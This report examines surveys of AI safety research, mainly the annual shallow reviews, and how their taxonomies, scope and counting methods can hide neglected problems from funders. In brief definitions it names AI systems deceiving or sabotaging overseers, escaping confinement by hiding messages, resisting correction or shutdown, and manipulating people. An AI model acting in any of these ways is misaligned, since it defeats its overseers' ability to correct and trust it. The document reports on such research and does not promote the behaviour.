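# Surveying AI Safety Research to Find Neglected Problems

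## What these surveys measure and why people make them

Surveys of AI safety research record which problems the field works on, who works on them and who funds the work. Some list research agendas, some count researchers or papers, and others tabulate grants or poll experts. Most appear as long posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites where people in the field publish and argue.

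Newcomers to the field and funders usually read a survey to find out which important safety problems are short of people or money. To answer that, they first need to know where the people and money already are, which is hard to find out for AI safety. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), the first of a series of annual lists, says at the start that existing maps were mostly too old to guide anyone. According to the review, the field had almost no common knowledge of what people were doing, what they had abandoned and what they had only renamed. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland gave much the same reason for writing *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022). *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) is meant for newcomers who want to see their options, policy staff who need someone to talk to, and funders who want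 to see quickly what already has money, though it says that serving the funders "proves to be hard".

### The basic terms

*AI safety research* is work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. One example is red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately attack a model to see how it fails. Every survey defines the field differently, so a total from any of them means little without its definition. The 2023 review began as a list of alignment work (getting a system to pursue the aims that people intend) and grew wider when readers pointed out that this would exclude most of what the field does. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers technical work intended to prevent future systems from having large unintended negative effects. It leaves out misuse, policy and AI rights, among other things, though it still has an entry for tests of whether models hold dangerous knowledge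 about biological and chemical weapons.

A *research agenda* is a line of work in which several papers and organisations share aims, methods or people. Agendas vary widely in how much anyone directs them. The 2025 review contrasts the tightly coherent work on "circuits" at the AI company Anthropic, where researchers trace the computations inside a network, with "iterative alignment", the everyday adjustment of models' outputs. Iterative alignment has no leader, and the people doing it hardly think of it as an agenda.

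A field's *research portfolio* is the distribution of its people, money and output over its problems and agendas. For example, the 2025 review lists 44 outputs for sparse coding, a technique for splitting a network's activity into interpretable parts. It lists 4 for mild optimisation, which aims at systems that settle for "good enough" instead of maximising. Both lists are selections, but they illustrate the kind of difference a portfolio shows.

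A *taxonomy* is the set of categories a survey uses to sort its material. The 2023 review had four top-level categories: understanding existing models, controlling them, using AI to solve the problem, and theory. Activation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity to steer its output, appeared under both of the first two, with about 15 people listed in one place and about 20 in the other. The two entries share some researchers and most papers, so adding the figures would count some people twice. A taxonomy also reflects who made it. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* warns that it probably leans towards the areas its author, a postdoctoral researcher, knows best.

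An *attention proxy* is something countable, such as papers, staff or dollars, used to estimate the effort a problem receives. The 2023 review says its funding and staff figures may be "a reasonable proxy", but some of them show how a proxy can mislead. It lists $5.3 million for control evaluations at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, and $5.3 million for Redwood's work on AI systems that tamper with measurements. Both figures are the whole organisation's money for the year, so neither shows how much went to the problem itself.

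An *FTE*, or full-time equivalent, is the work of one full-time person, so two researchers who each spend half their week on a project count as one FTE. Calculating FTEs requires knowing how many hours part-time workers put in, and surveyors seldom have that information. For the interpretability work of EleutherAI, a research group with many volunteers, the 2023 review estimates about 12 FTEs plus some 50 part-time volunteers. If each volunteer worked four hours of a forty-hour week, the total would be about 17 FTEs; at twenty hours, it would be about 37.

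### Neglect, and problems that are hard to see

A *neglected problem* is one that gets much less effort than its importance and tractability would justify. Importance means how much harm a solution would prevent, and tractability means how much closer more work would bring a solution. A problem with three researchers may not be neglected if it is minor or nobody has an idea where to start, and one with three hundred may be if a great deal depends on it and there are obvious experiments still to run. Funders need to know what the next researcher or dollar would achieve, and a count of current effort gives them only part of the answer. As the 2024 review notes, activity is not the same as progress, so the count also doesn't show whether a problem is getting solved.

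Some problems may get little effort because few people can see them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and a longtime writer on AI safety, introduced the current terms for this idea in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). He calls a safety problem *legible* if company leaders and government policymakers can readily recognise or understand it, so that they are unlikely to allow deployment of an AI system while it looks unsolved. An *illegible* problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well deploy the system without a solution. Dai treats the two as a binary for simplicity, but notes that they are ends of a spectrum. His example of a legible problem, for most AI companies, is a model that helps with terrorism on request. His follow-up post, *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), points to the philosophical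 competence of AI systems as an illegible one. Forethought, a research organisation that interviewed him for its podcast, describes illegible problems as crucially important issues that almost nobody is paying attention to.

Dai's main argument is that if leaders hold back a system only because of the problems they can see, solving a visible problem brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the rest. Work on legible problems would then have low or even negative expected value, and the best strategy would be to make illegible problems legible. Several commenters doubted the premise. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler".

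The claim relevant to surveys does not depend on that premise. Dai writes, in one sentence of the post, that when leaders and policymakers can't see a problem, the people who do and pay for research are more likely to miss it too, which leaves it neglected. This assumes that the different audiences share at least some blind spots, and that researchers and funders put little into problems they do not recognise. Dai offers no measurements for either assumption. The second is close to common sense, though a funder can support an able person without understanding the problem that person works on.

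The first step is weaker, because legibility depends on who is looking. A commenter on Dai's post suggested that many researchers who work on present-day systems see their own problems clearly and believe that executives do not. Such a problem would be illegible in Dai's sense even if many people were working on it. Another commenter gave the example of gradual disempowerment, the worry that people could slowly lose power to AI systems even if each system does what it should. Some groups find this problem obvious, while others see no issue once alignment is solved. These cases are compatible with Dai's claim, which is only that illegibility to one audience makes illegibility to the others more likely. But they mean that nobody can infer from a problem's obscurity to executives that few people work on it, so someone has to count how many do.

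Obscure problems may also be obscure because they matter less. One commenter wanted lists of neglected problems published, but expected many of the entries to be "neglected for good reason". A commenter on the follow-up post suggested a way to test this, arguing that the longer a problem has circulated without anyone explaining clearly how it leads to catastrophe, the more likely it is that leaving it unsolved won't cause one. But working out such an explanation takes effort, and obscure problems receive little. The commenter partly anticipated this objection and proposed that people log the hours they spend trying. Such a log would help distinguish problems that many people had tried and failed to connect to a disaster from those nobody had tried to connect to one.

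Surveys are useful because gaps in a research portfolio show up only once someone has listed what is in it, but their counts are suspect because they best capture work that is already easy to recognise. A surveyor finds work through papers, job titles and grant descriptions, which all presuppose that somebody has already named the problem. The 2025 review reports that it tried to include early-stage and illegible work but in general failed, and "mostly capture[d] legible work on legible problems", meaning things that one can already write a paper on. Dai's threshold is different, since plenty of publishable problems would mean nothing to a minister or a chief executive, but the bias is in the same direction. The review also draws only on public information and largely omits privately shared documents and chat servers, where people tend to discuss half-formed ideas. A high count is therefore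 decent evidence that people are working on a problem, but a low count could mean either that few people are or that the surveyor did not know what to search for.

### A short history of the genre

The present line of surveys began as advice to donors. A writer who posts as Larks published *2016 AI risk literature review and charity comparison* (2016), followed by a new edition every year up to 2021. Larks went through the field one organisation at a time, comparing each one's research that year with its budget. This arrangement helps donors choose between charities, but anyone who wants to know how much work a given problem gets has to piece the answer together from many entries.

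In 2022 the emphasis moved to who was doing what. Thomas and Eli spent about 75 hours on their overview, which lists 24 organisations, academic groups and research programmes in a table with separate columns for the problem, the approach and the scale of the effort. Separating problem from approach is useful because teams with different methods may be working on the same problem. The problem column is partly guesswork, and the entries for Anthropic, Redwood and a group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute have question marks. The entry for FAR, an organisation that incubates new research agendas, is "many", and DeepMind's is "many" followed by two examples. The scale column mixes units, from one person's summer project to DeepMind's 20 to 25 FTEs on alignment, and gives no number for some university groups. Thomas and Eli also acknowledge that they knew little of the academic work and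 included only a few academics.

The annual shallow reviews started in November 2023 with a list by two writers who post as technicalities and Stag. They said that, unlike Larks, they did not mainly aim to direct donations. They also listed agendas instead of organisations, so a large laboratory and a lone researcher could share an entry. The second review came out on 29 December 2024, with Stephen McAleese, jordine and David Mathers as additional authors. McAleese had already published an overview of the field's funding in July 2023, so the people who survey agendas and the people who survey funding overlap. The third review followed in December 2025 as a project of Arb Research, funded by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Surveys of this field go out of date fast. In 2023 technicalities judged that the active agendas had "changed completely" during five years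 in the field.

### One project in four surveys

Suppose an AI company has a team that studies deception with interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what a network computes internally. Four people work on the project full time and two work on it half time. They train probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to flag statements that the model represents as false. Over the year they publish two papers. One has "deception" in its title, and they present the other as a study of how models represent truth. A university lab that works with them holds a $200,000 grant for "interpretability research".

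An agenda list spreads the team's papers across entries and doesn't show the team as a unit. The 2025 review has at least four entries where the papers could appear: lie and deception detectors, monitoring concepts, pragmatic interpretability, and AI deception evals (tests that demonstrate deceptive behaviour). Work can appear in more than one entry, so two papers could produce as many as eight listings. On the review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), an entry gives the agenda's aim, its theory of change (how the work is supposed to reduce risk), some names and an estimate of FTEs. One or two of the team's members might be named, and the FTE estimate would combine its staff with everyone else working on the agenda.

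A headcount records the team's five FTEs but may not show what they work on. A surveyor who gives each organisation one category and files this company under "language-model safety" will count all five there. A paper count depends on the search terms, and searching titles for "deception" finds one paper but misses the other. The grant table lists the university lab's $200,000 under interpretability but nothing for the team, because the company pays the team's salaries out of its own budget.

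| Method | What it records | Result under "deception" |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda list | Two papers, in up to four entries | Two entries with the word in their names |
| Headcount | 5 FTEs, under "language-model safety" | 0 FTEs |
| Paper count | One paper, by title search | 1 paper |
| Grant table | $200,000, under "interpretability" | $0 |

Every row is accurate by its own rules. A funder who saw only the grant table could conclude that nobody pays for work on deception, while a newcomer who saw only the agenda list might think the area is busy. Suppose one of the six also spends her Fridays questioning the whole project by asking whether a model has beliefs in the sense that people using the probes assume. She has a shared document but no paper, and her question has no standard name. The headcount includes her Fridays as language-model safety, but the other three methods don't record them.

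## Annual reviews that list research agendas

The annual shallow reviews are the main series of agenda lists, and the latest is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. It covers 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions, so a fourth edition on the same schedule would appear around the end of 2026. A team member told a commenter that the team was considering updating the review in real time instead. The team already does some of this by editing corrections into the post and keeping a browsable version on a website.

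### How the team made the 2025 list

The team searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" (a rival term among academics) in the title or abstract. It also collected every paper by about 120 AI safety researchers, all posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research, and all LessWrong posts filed under AI. The remaining links came from four people's running reading lists, a year of unsystematic reading on Twitter, and the pages of several conferences and workshops.

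In the post's introduction, the team claims to have processed every arXiv paper on alignment, but a search for three phrases cannot find them all. A paper on how models hide their abilities during tests might use none of the phrases. The team would still find it if one of the 120 researchers had written it or one of the four people had put it on a reading list. Both routes favour authors who are already known in the field, so the team is most likely to miss papers by unknown academics who use unusual vocabulary.

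The team first collected links by hand. At around 300, with the number growing fast, it wrote software to crawl the sources and ended up with more than 3,000 candidates. A language model removed the links that looked irrelevant and suggested an agenda for each of the rest. According to *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, this step had "systematic omissions", so people then checked and reclassified the filtered links by hand.

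That manual pass covered the links the model had kept. The team set the filter conservatively, so it presumably kept doubtful cases, and people added many more links afterwards. Still, the model could have rejected a relevant paper without anyone on the team reading its title. Outsiders can check for this because the team published its code and data, including 3,300 candidate links.

In one passage, the team reports scraping more than 2,000 links and including about 700 in the review, but in others it gives the totals as more than 3,000 and about 800. This report uses the larger figures because they fit the published material better. The data contain 3,300 candidates, and the output counts printed beside the entries add up to about 820.

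Those 820 listings include duplicates, so the number of separate works is smaller. Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, is listed four times, once in the entry for Anthropic, once under tests of model capabilities, and twice under "Various Redteams". The stated total for that last category is 57, but this counts Petri and a study of misbehaving AI agents twice each and includes a funder's list of research it would like to pay for. Without these, there are 54 separate pieces of research.

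To sort the links, the team drafted categories from the previous year's list, its own expertise and the first batch of papers. It also tried having a language model derive categories from the papers, with poor results. Team members then divided about 70 agendas among themselves, and split or merged many of them along the way. They spent about two hours on each entry, or about 140 hours in total, compared with about one hour per entry for *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. The sparse coding entry lists 44 outputs, so two hours leaves less than three minutes for each. The team also says its members are specialists in almost none of the subjects.

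The team consulted specialists at the end, showing a draft of about 80 pages to 10 friends in AI safety and later asking 50 technical researchers for a quick review of the parts they knew best. It thanks 34 people by name, several of whom appear in the entries, including Vanessa Kosoy, whose learning-theoretic agenda aims at a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment. People like Kosoy can quickly spot a wrong description of their own work, but they are less likely to notice that a neighbouring subject is missing, since the team asked them to concentrate on what they knew.

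### Invented titles

The checks let through at least one bad entry. AE Studio, a company with an alignment research team, looks for promising ideas that others have overlooked and builds prototypes of them, under an agenda called "neglected approaches". After the review came out, a commenter from AE Studio pointed out that all three papers in the company's entry had invented titles, one of them "Learning Representations of Alignment". The links led to real work with different titles. The entry also cited a critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", which had "example-critique" in its web address and did not seem to exist.

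The team has corrected the entry. The 2025 review now lists the three real papers the commenter supplied, and its critiques field is empty. The entry's page on the website, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, also begins with the title of a real paper about making AI agents more honest.

The commenter suspected a language model and wondered how many other entries had the same problem. When another reader asked how much of the post AI had written, a team member replied that people had written all of it and pointed to the team's disclosed uses of language models, which include extracting details about each paper and formatting the final text. Either step could have produced the false titles, since the links beneath them were correct. The invented critique is harder to explain this way, because it didn't correspond to any real document.

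At least one other entry has errors. In July 2026 the post still credited the same paper to Nevan Wichers and colleagues in one entry and to Said Boulite and colleagues in another. The paper is about inoculation prompting, which means asking a model for mild misbehaviour during training. The second entry, on synthetic data, lists Wichers as a researcher but not Boulite, so the credit to Boulite is probably wrong. Nobody seems to have checked a random sample of the listings to find out how common such mistakes are.

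Wrong titles and authors matter little to someone counting work on a problem if the number of outputs is right, and AE Studio's entry listed three both before and after the correction. The false critique was more misleading because it made the approach look contested. Even with it removed, the approach may have critics the review doesn't list, since the team describes its coverage of critiques as probably "severely lacking".

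### Why the number of links grew

The 2023 review had about 200 links, the 2024 review about 300 and the 2025 review about 800. *Methodology* explains the latest increase: "We looked harder and the field has grown." It estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year. If the number of links grew at the same rate, the field's growth would account for about 60 of the roughly 500 extra links, and the harder search for the rest.

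If the number of links had grown only as fast as the field, by 20%, the 300 links of 2024 would have become 360 in 2025. The other 440 would then be the result of a more thorough search, with software, more hours per entry and new sections, such as those on AI companies and training data. This split is approximate because the team doesn't say whether its 20% refers to people, papers or something else. But even if the field had doubled in size, that would explain only 300 of the 500 extra links.

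The same caution applies to single agendas. An agenda that went from 6 links in 2024 to 16 in 2025 would only have kept pace with the review as a whole, and might have the same people working on it. One that stayed at 6 might have lost people, because the team searched much harder for its papers and found no more than before.

### What the scope leaves out

The team defines AI safety to include capability restraint (limiting how capable AI systems become), instruction-following, value alignment, control and awareness of risk, but it leaves out most work on capability restraint. It also excludes misuse, policy, AI rights, strategy, general tests of capability, and work close to products or regulation, such as technical standards and highly secure data centres. In the Alignment Forum copy of the post, Arb Research adds, "We don't cover security or resilience at all."

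A funder who wants to know whether anyone is working to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would find no agenda for this in the review. The funder could conclude that nobody is working on the problem and pay a new group to do so, even though the review's team never set out to look for such work.

An exclusion can also make an organisation look inactive. The entry for xAI describes its safety teams as "nominally focussed on misuse" and lists no outputs. Because the review excludes misuse, the lack of outputs could mean either that xAI published no safety work or that its work didn't qualify.

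Partial exclusions are harder to notice. The team excludes general tests of capability, yet its entry for capability tests has 34 outputs, more than all but two other agendas. It also excludes security, yet it lists three outputs on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Readers who see those three papers will probably conclude that few people work on data poisoning, whereas a missing entry might have led them to check the scope. The team may have included only the few papers it found while searching for something else.

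The team also misses unpublished work, which is one reason for its admission that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". The number of people involved seems to matter less. The 2025 review lists six outputs for brainlike-AGI safety, which tries to work out how brain circuits produce social and moral instincts, though the website names only one researcher, Steven Byrnes. The team could find his work because he publishes regularly on a subject with a fixed name.

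### From "control" to "black-box"

Until 2025 these reviews mainly divided research by its purpose, into understanding AI models and controlling them. The 2025 edition instead divides it by how much researchers can see of the model, into black-box and white-box safety. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods examine the computations inside it.

The table below shows the number of agendas under each main heading, excluding the section on AI companies, and the sum of the output counts printed beside them. Works that appear in several entries are counted once for each.

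| Heading | What it covers | Agendas | Listed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | Understanding and controlling behaviour from outside | 25 | 222 |
| White-box safety | Interpretability | 14 | 202 |
| Evals | Tests of abilities and behaviour | 12 | 183 |
| Theory | Mathematical and philosophical foundations | 9 | 65 |
| Multi-agent first | Several AIs, or AIs within institutions | 6 | 62 |
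| Make AI solve it | Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 5 | 25 |
| Safety by construction | Systems designed to come with assurances | 3 | 13 |

In the first two rows, black-box work seems slightly ahead of white-box work, but that depends on where the team put one agenda, unlearning, which means removing knowledge or abilities from a trained model. The team filed unlearning under black-box safety but described it as a mixture, and labeled 8 of the agenda's 18 outputs "mostly white-box" and only 5 "mostly black-box". Moving unlearning to the white-box heading would put white-box work ahead by 220 outputs to 204. The placement of evals matters even more. They have their own heading, but most of them test a model from the outside, and counting them as black-box work could nearly double the black-box total.

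Comparisons between years are even less reliable because the categories change. Activation engineering appeared under both understanding and control in 2023 but is now under white-box safety, so the total for "control" would lose this work even if nobody had stopped doing it. "Control" has also changed meaning. In 2025 it refers to one black-box agenda, with 22 outputs, on getting useful work safely out of a model that may be trying to sabotage its overseers.

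The agendas under the headings have changed as well. The team describes them as "less charisma-based and more about solution type", so work that an earlier edition grouped around a well-known researcher may now be split across several entries. The team also considers this taxonomy specific to 2025 and expects to adapt it in later years. Sorting the roughly 300 links from 2024 again under the 2025 agendas would give the most reliable comparison. This would remove the effect of the new categories, but not the effect of the wider search. At five minutes a link, it would take one person about 25 hours.

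### The same research in another taxonomy

The taxonomy mentioned earlier, by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, divides the field differently. One of its groups has four topics, which cover much of the same ground as the 14 white-box agendas in the 2025 review.

| Topic in the postdoc's taxonomy | Where the 2025 review puts the work |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | Several white-box agendas, including reverse engineering and sparse coding |
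| Behavioural analysis and probing | Probing under white-box; much of the study of behaviour under black-box |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | One white-box agenda, "Extracting latent knowledge" |
| Model editing and machine unlearning | Unlearning under black-box; activation engineering under white-box |

Only the third topic, finding out what a model internally represents as true even when its answers contradict it, matches a single agenda. For the other three, a count of "interpretability" research would depend on which taxonomy the surveyor used. Unlearning alone would add 18 outputs under the postdoc's scheme and none under the review's.

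The two taxonomies also suggest different gaps. The postdoc's taxonomy has topics for privacy, model theft and uncertainty quantification (measuring how confident a system should be), but the review has no agenda for any of them. The review has six agendas for alignment among several AI systems, while the postdoc's taxonomy has one topic. The review also has an agenda, with 12 outputs, for tracing a model's behaviour back to particular training examples, and the postdoc's taxonomy has no topic for this.

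The review omits model theft because the team excludes security. Scope less easily explains why uncertainty quantification is missing, since the postdoc counts it as technical safety research. The team's search may have missed these papers because their abstracts rarely mention "AI safety", or the team may have found them and judged them irrelevant. The published list of candidates could show which happened, because it includes the links that the team rejected.

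*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international report from July, is organized in a way that suits government advisers and scientists, who often want to follow an AI system through its development. It starts with risk assessment, and its chapter on development goes from defining a system's purpose through design to verification. It also has headings for secure evaluation infrastructure and downstream effects, both largely outside the shallow review's scope.

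A funder who finds an empty area in one taxonomy can look for it in another and check the scope of both. If the second lists work there, the first surveyor's choices may explain the gap. An area that is empty in both is somewhat more likely to be a real gap, though two surveyors who read the same papers can easily miss the same work.

### Agendas that have stopped

The reviews also record agendas that people have given up. The 2025 review has a "Graveyard" at the bottom for agendas known to be inactive, including "Half of FAIR including JEPA". FAIR is a research laboratory at Meta, and JEPA is a type of model that learns to predict abstract representations of its data. A separate list covers organisations that are still active but published no technical safety work that the team knew of that year, such as Coordinal Research and Workshop Labs. The team asked people from most of these agendas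 whether it had missed anything.

A count of papers can't make this distinction, because it would be zero for an abandoned agenda, for a busy group that hadn't published, and for an idea nobody had tried. Each calls for a different response from a funder. The busy group may only need time, and the untried idea may deserve a first grant. With the abandoned agenda, the funder should first find out why people left, and the name in the Graveyard shows that there is somebody to ask.

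In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published negative results on sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, and announced that it was giving them lower priority. A paper count would include this as one more publication on sparse coding, making the agenda look more active. The review lists it among the critiques of that agenda, where a newcomer considering the subject can see that a leading team has cut back.

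Researchers may still be working on a problem whose agenda is listed as inactive, so a funder can't infer from the label that the problem is neglected. The Graveyard also contains "Science of Evals", research into how well tests of AI systems measure what they are supposed to measure. Other parts of the same review list a study of best practices for building rigorous tests of AI agents, and a research note reporting that one set of tests for scheming had limited power to predict the results of another. Both address the problem that "Science of Evals" was about.

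## Matching research agendas to lists of problems

An agenda list has no entry for a problem that nobody has worked on, because there are no papers or people to list. Another method starts with a list of problems that need solving. The surveyor marks which agendas would help with each problem if they succeeded, then looks for problems with few marks. This can reveal a problem that nobody has worked on, provided it is on the list.

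The annual shallow reviews mark which problems an agenda could help with. Entries in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* already had a line for these "orthodox alignment problems", and a reader of that review asked for a one-screen table with the problems along one side. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), on the review's website, gives the totals for 2025. The 13 problems come from *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) by David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad.

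### The 13 problems and their counts

Three of the problems concern a "pivotal process", which means a course of action big enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

| Problem | In plain words | Agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Goals misgeneralise | An AI behaves well in training but pursues the wrong goal in new situations | 29 |
| Superintelligence can fool human supervisors | An AI far more capable than people deceives those who oversee it | 26 |
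| Value is fragile and hard to specify | A small error in describing what people want could be disastrous | 24 |
| Superintelligence can hack software supervisors | An AI exploits flaws in the programs that monitor it | 13 |
| Instrumental convergence | AIs with very different goals all have reason to seek survival and resources | 8 |
| A boxed AI might escape | A confined AI gets out, for example by hiding messages in its output | 8 |
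| Corrigibility is "anti-natural" | An AI with a goal has reason to resist correction or shutdown | 6 |
| Fair pivotal processes | Preventing a catastrophe should not mean sacrificing some people's interests or concentrating power | 4 |
| Humans can't join a "values handshake" | People may be unable to bargain with superintelligent AIs as equals | 3 |
| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | An AI that thinks like a person could do the harm that people do | 3 |
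| Someone else deploys first | A careless developer overtakes a careful one | 3 |
| Pivotal processes need dangerous capabilities | Preventing a catastrophe may take an AI that is itself dangerous | 1 |
| Pivotal processes need incomprehensible plans | The plan may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

The first three rows hold 79 of the 128 marks, or 62%. A row can have few marks for several reasons, so the problems at the bottom of the table are not necessarily neglected.

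### What a low count means

The zero in the last row is open to dispute. davidad wrote his list to show how his research programme, Safeguarded AI, would deal with each problem if the programme proved feasible. For plans that are too complex to understand, he proposes that people check only the model of the world and the safety requirements, which are much simpler than the plan. Software would then prove that the plan meets the requirements. The 2025 review lists this kind of work under an agenda called Guaranteed-Safe AI and includes davidad among the agenda's researchers. Arb Research matched this agenda to five problems, but not to incomprehensible plans.

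The team may have doubted that davidad's method would work, but they were supposed to mark each agenda as if it would succeed. His post offers an answer to all 13 problems. If the team had marked Guaranteed-Safe AI accordingly, the table would have eight more marks and no empty row. According to *Methodology*, the marks are the team's "best guess". A wrong guess can determine whether a problem with an empty row looks abandoned, but it hardly matters in a row with 29 marks.

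The list also reflects one school's view of the field. The website calls the list "noncanonical" and says that each problem is a core challenge or assumption in that view. The three problems about pivotal processes have only five marks between them, and they matter mainly to people who think that preventing catastrophe requires one decisive course of action. Many researchers disagree. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs work on iterative alignment, which it describes as based on the assumption that "things are generally smooth". People who expect smooth progress have little reason to start an agenda on pivotal processes, so the low counts may reflect disagreement more than a failure to notice the problems.

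The review's scope explains some of the other low counts. davidad's answer to the risk that someone else deploys first is a worldwide limit on computing power, enforced by monitoring, but the review excludes policy. The row for this problem still has three marks. One belongs to AE Studio's "neglected approaches", presumably because the company looks for safety methods that also make models more capable, which competitors would want to adopt. The counts also leave out work like that of the reader who asked for a table in 2024, who works on collective intelligence. This reader said the work wasn't really technical AI safety but was aimed directly at two of the problems, someone else deploying first and fair pivotal processes.

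Agendas also differ greatly in size, yet each adds one mark to a row. Sparse coding and the learning-theoretic agenda both have marks for value specification and misgeneralisation. In the agenda table on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website, sparse coding has an estimated 50 to 100 FTEs and the learning-theoretic agenda has 3. The three agendas marked for the values handshake have an estimated 14 to 113 FTEs in total. The agendas in that row could therefore have more people than those in some rows with more marks, although nobody knows how much of their time these people spend on the values handshake.

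An agenda can have several marks, and the number depends more on its ambition than on its size. Activation engineering, with 20 to 100 FTEs, has one mark, for value specification. Three agendas about aligning AI with institutions, social rules and whole economic or cultural systems have five marks each, with only 15 to 25 FTEs between them. One of these, "Aligning to context", rests on the claim that many classical alignment problems come from a single mistake about what human values are. If that is right, correcting the mistake would help with many problems at once, and the team has marked the agenda accordingly. But the marks don't take into account how likely an agenda is to succeed, so a few people with a sweeping theory can make more problems look better served than a large group with a modest method can.

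The number of marks in a row also depends on how the team divides agendas. "Theory for aligning multiple AIs" and "Tools for aligning multiple AIs" have the same three marks, and seven of the nine people named under the second also appear under the first. If the team had merged the two, three rows would have lost a mark even though the research was the same. The choice of problems also affects the count, since nearly any work on human preferences fits under "value is fragile", while "incomprehensible plans" describes one difficulty with one kind of strategy.

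Tests of AI models are hard to place in such a table because they measure a danger without removing it. For that reason, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* put "none" for its general entry on capability and safety evaluations. In 2025 the team marked "Various Redteams" as addressing two problems, misgeneralisation and escape, although attacking a model exposes flaws without fixing them. Evals made up nearly a quarter of the listed outputs in 2025, so a stricter or looser rule for them could change many marks.

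### Checking five of Wei Dai's problems

In *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Wei Dai collected 25 problems from his earlier writing. He grouped them under philosophy, weaknesses in particular ideas, the interaction of human nature with AI, and strategy. Few of them overlap with davidad's 13 problems, so they offer a separate test of the review's agendas.

The worked check below compares five of Dai's entries with the agendas' descriptions and is not a published result. The five illustrate different outcomes and are not a random sample, so they don't show what share of his list is missing from the review.

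*Conflicts between people's values.* The review lists an agenda on this problem, "Aligned to who?", for research into technical ways to respect the differing values of people and communities. The agenda has 9 outputs and an estimated 5 to 15 FTEs.

*Decision theory* is the study of how a rational agent should choose. The description of the agent foundations agenda lists it among several topics that might help to align a superintelligence, so the problem can be matched to that agenda. But the agenda's 10 outputs also cover agency, optimisation and abstraction, and the total doesn't show how many are about decision theory.

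The review covers part of the problem of AI manipulating people. Its agenda on AI deception evals includes manipulation, but the aim is to stop models from fooling their supervisors. Dai lists manipulation alongside other ways AI could corrupt human values, such as giving people too much power. An AI could persuade millions of users to want something harmful without hiding anything from the company that runs it.

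In a discussion under *A list of core AI safety problems*, a commenter raised the possibility of AI-powered propaganda that makes everyone "effectively insane" and asked how anybody could specify its absence without first settling what people should value. davidad answered that his system would accept only arguments that a plan meets its specification, so the AI would have no occasion to argue about values. If someone deliberately built a system to produce propaganda, he would count this as misuse, under the problem of someone else deploying first. The commenter remained unconvinced, because an AI that acts in the world has many side effects and they didn't see how the system would allow those but rule out propaganda. Someone searching the list's 13 problems for work on mass persuasion would be unlikely to look under the problem of someone else deploying first.

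Dai worries that power will become concentrated after AGI (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people), because AIs will be so good at coordinating that ever larger organisations will have an advantage. This problem is mostly outside the review's scope, which excludes strategy and indirect risks, but one small agenda, "Aligning what?", treats economic systems as something to align.

*AI philosophical competence.* Dai thinks AI systems will need to be good at philosophy to help with safety research and to avoid catastrophic philosophical errors after AGI. The review includes several agendas on using AI for alignment, but their descriptions cover supervising, explaining and improving models, and none mentions philosophical skill. In agent foundations, people do the philosophy. The review's scope doesn't clearly exclude the problem, so it counts as missing.

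However, a commenter on Dai's post doubted that anyone could make AI better at philosophy faster than it gets better at everything else. The necessary skills, such as reasoning precisely and noticing one's own confusion, are central to general capability. If the commenter is right, some relevant work may already be part of ordinary capabilities research, which a safety survey would not cover.

### A list from a larger group

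Dai's list and davidad's each come from one person, while more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Contributors included people from AI companies, government safety institutes, universities and civil society. The organisers revised the draft over several rounds of comments, aiming to keep the points of broad agreement. The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), had more than 100 participants from 11 countries and drew on existing research priorities from organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute.

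The 2026 Singapore Consensus sorts its priorities for policymakers into seven areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety and image-based abuse, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models (which anyone can download), and loss of control. Of these, davidad's list focuses only on loss of control. Neither he nor Dai lists nonconsensual sexual images, which the Consensus's contributors treat as a growing emergency. The main report, in turn, has no research priority for pivotal processes or values handshakes.

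The 2026 edition made societal resilience a main area of its own because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Dai and davidad write mostly about systems far more capable than those involved in the incidents, which explains part of the difference between the lists.

The table below extends the worked check to the 2026 edition's main report.

| Wei Dai's entry | 2025 shallow review | 2026 Singapore Consensus |
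|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between people's values | Has an agenda | Included, as pluralistic alignment |
| Decision theory | Part of an agenda | Absent |
| Manipulation of people by AI | Partly covered | Included, with tests for manipulation and work on users' mental health |
| Concentration of power after AGI | Mostly outside the scope | Partly covered, under gradual disempowerment |
| AI philosophical competence | Missing | Absent |

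Dai's two philosophical entries are absent from the Singapore column, as one would expect from how the organisers made the document. A process that keeps what a hundred people agree on will probably drop a problem that only a few of them recognise, however serious it is. A problem's absence therefore shows a lack of consensus, but is little evidence of whether the problem matters or whether anyone is working on it.

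Inclusion in the Singapore Consensus doesn't show that a problem needs more researchers. Its contributors disagreed about how to rank the priorities. They describe the science on child safety as comparatively mature and say the main obstacles are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can remove. New research could help with the safeguards, but companies could adopt many existing tools without it.

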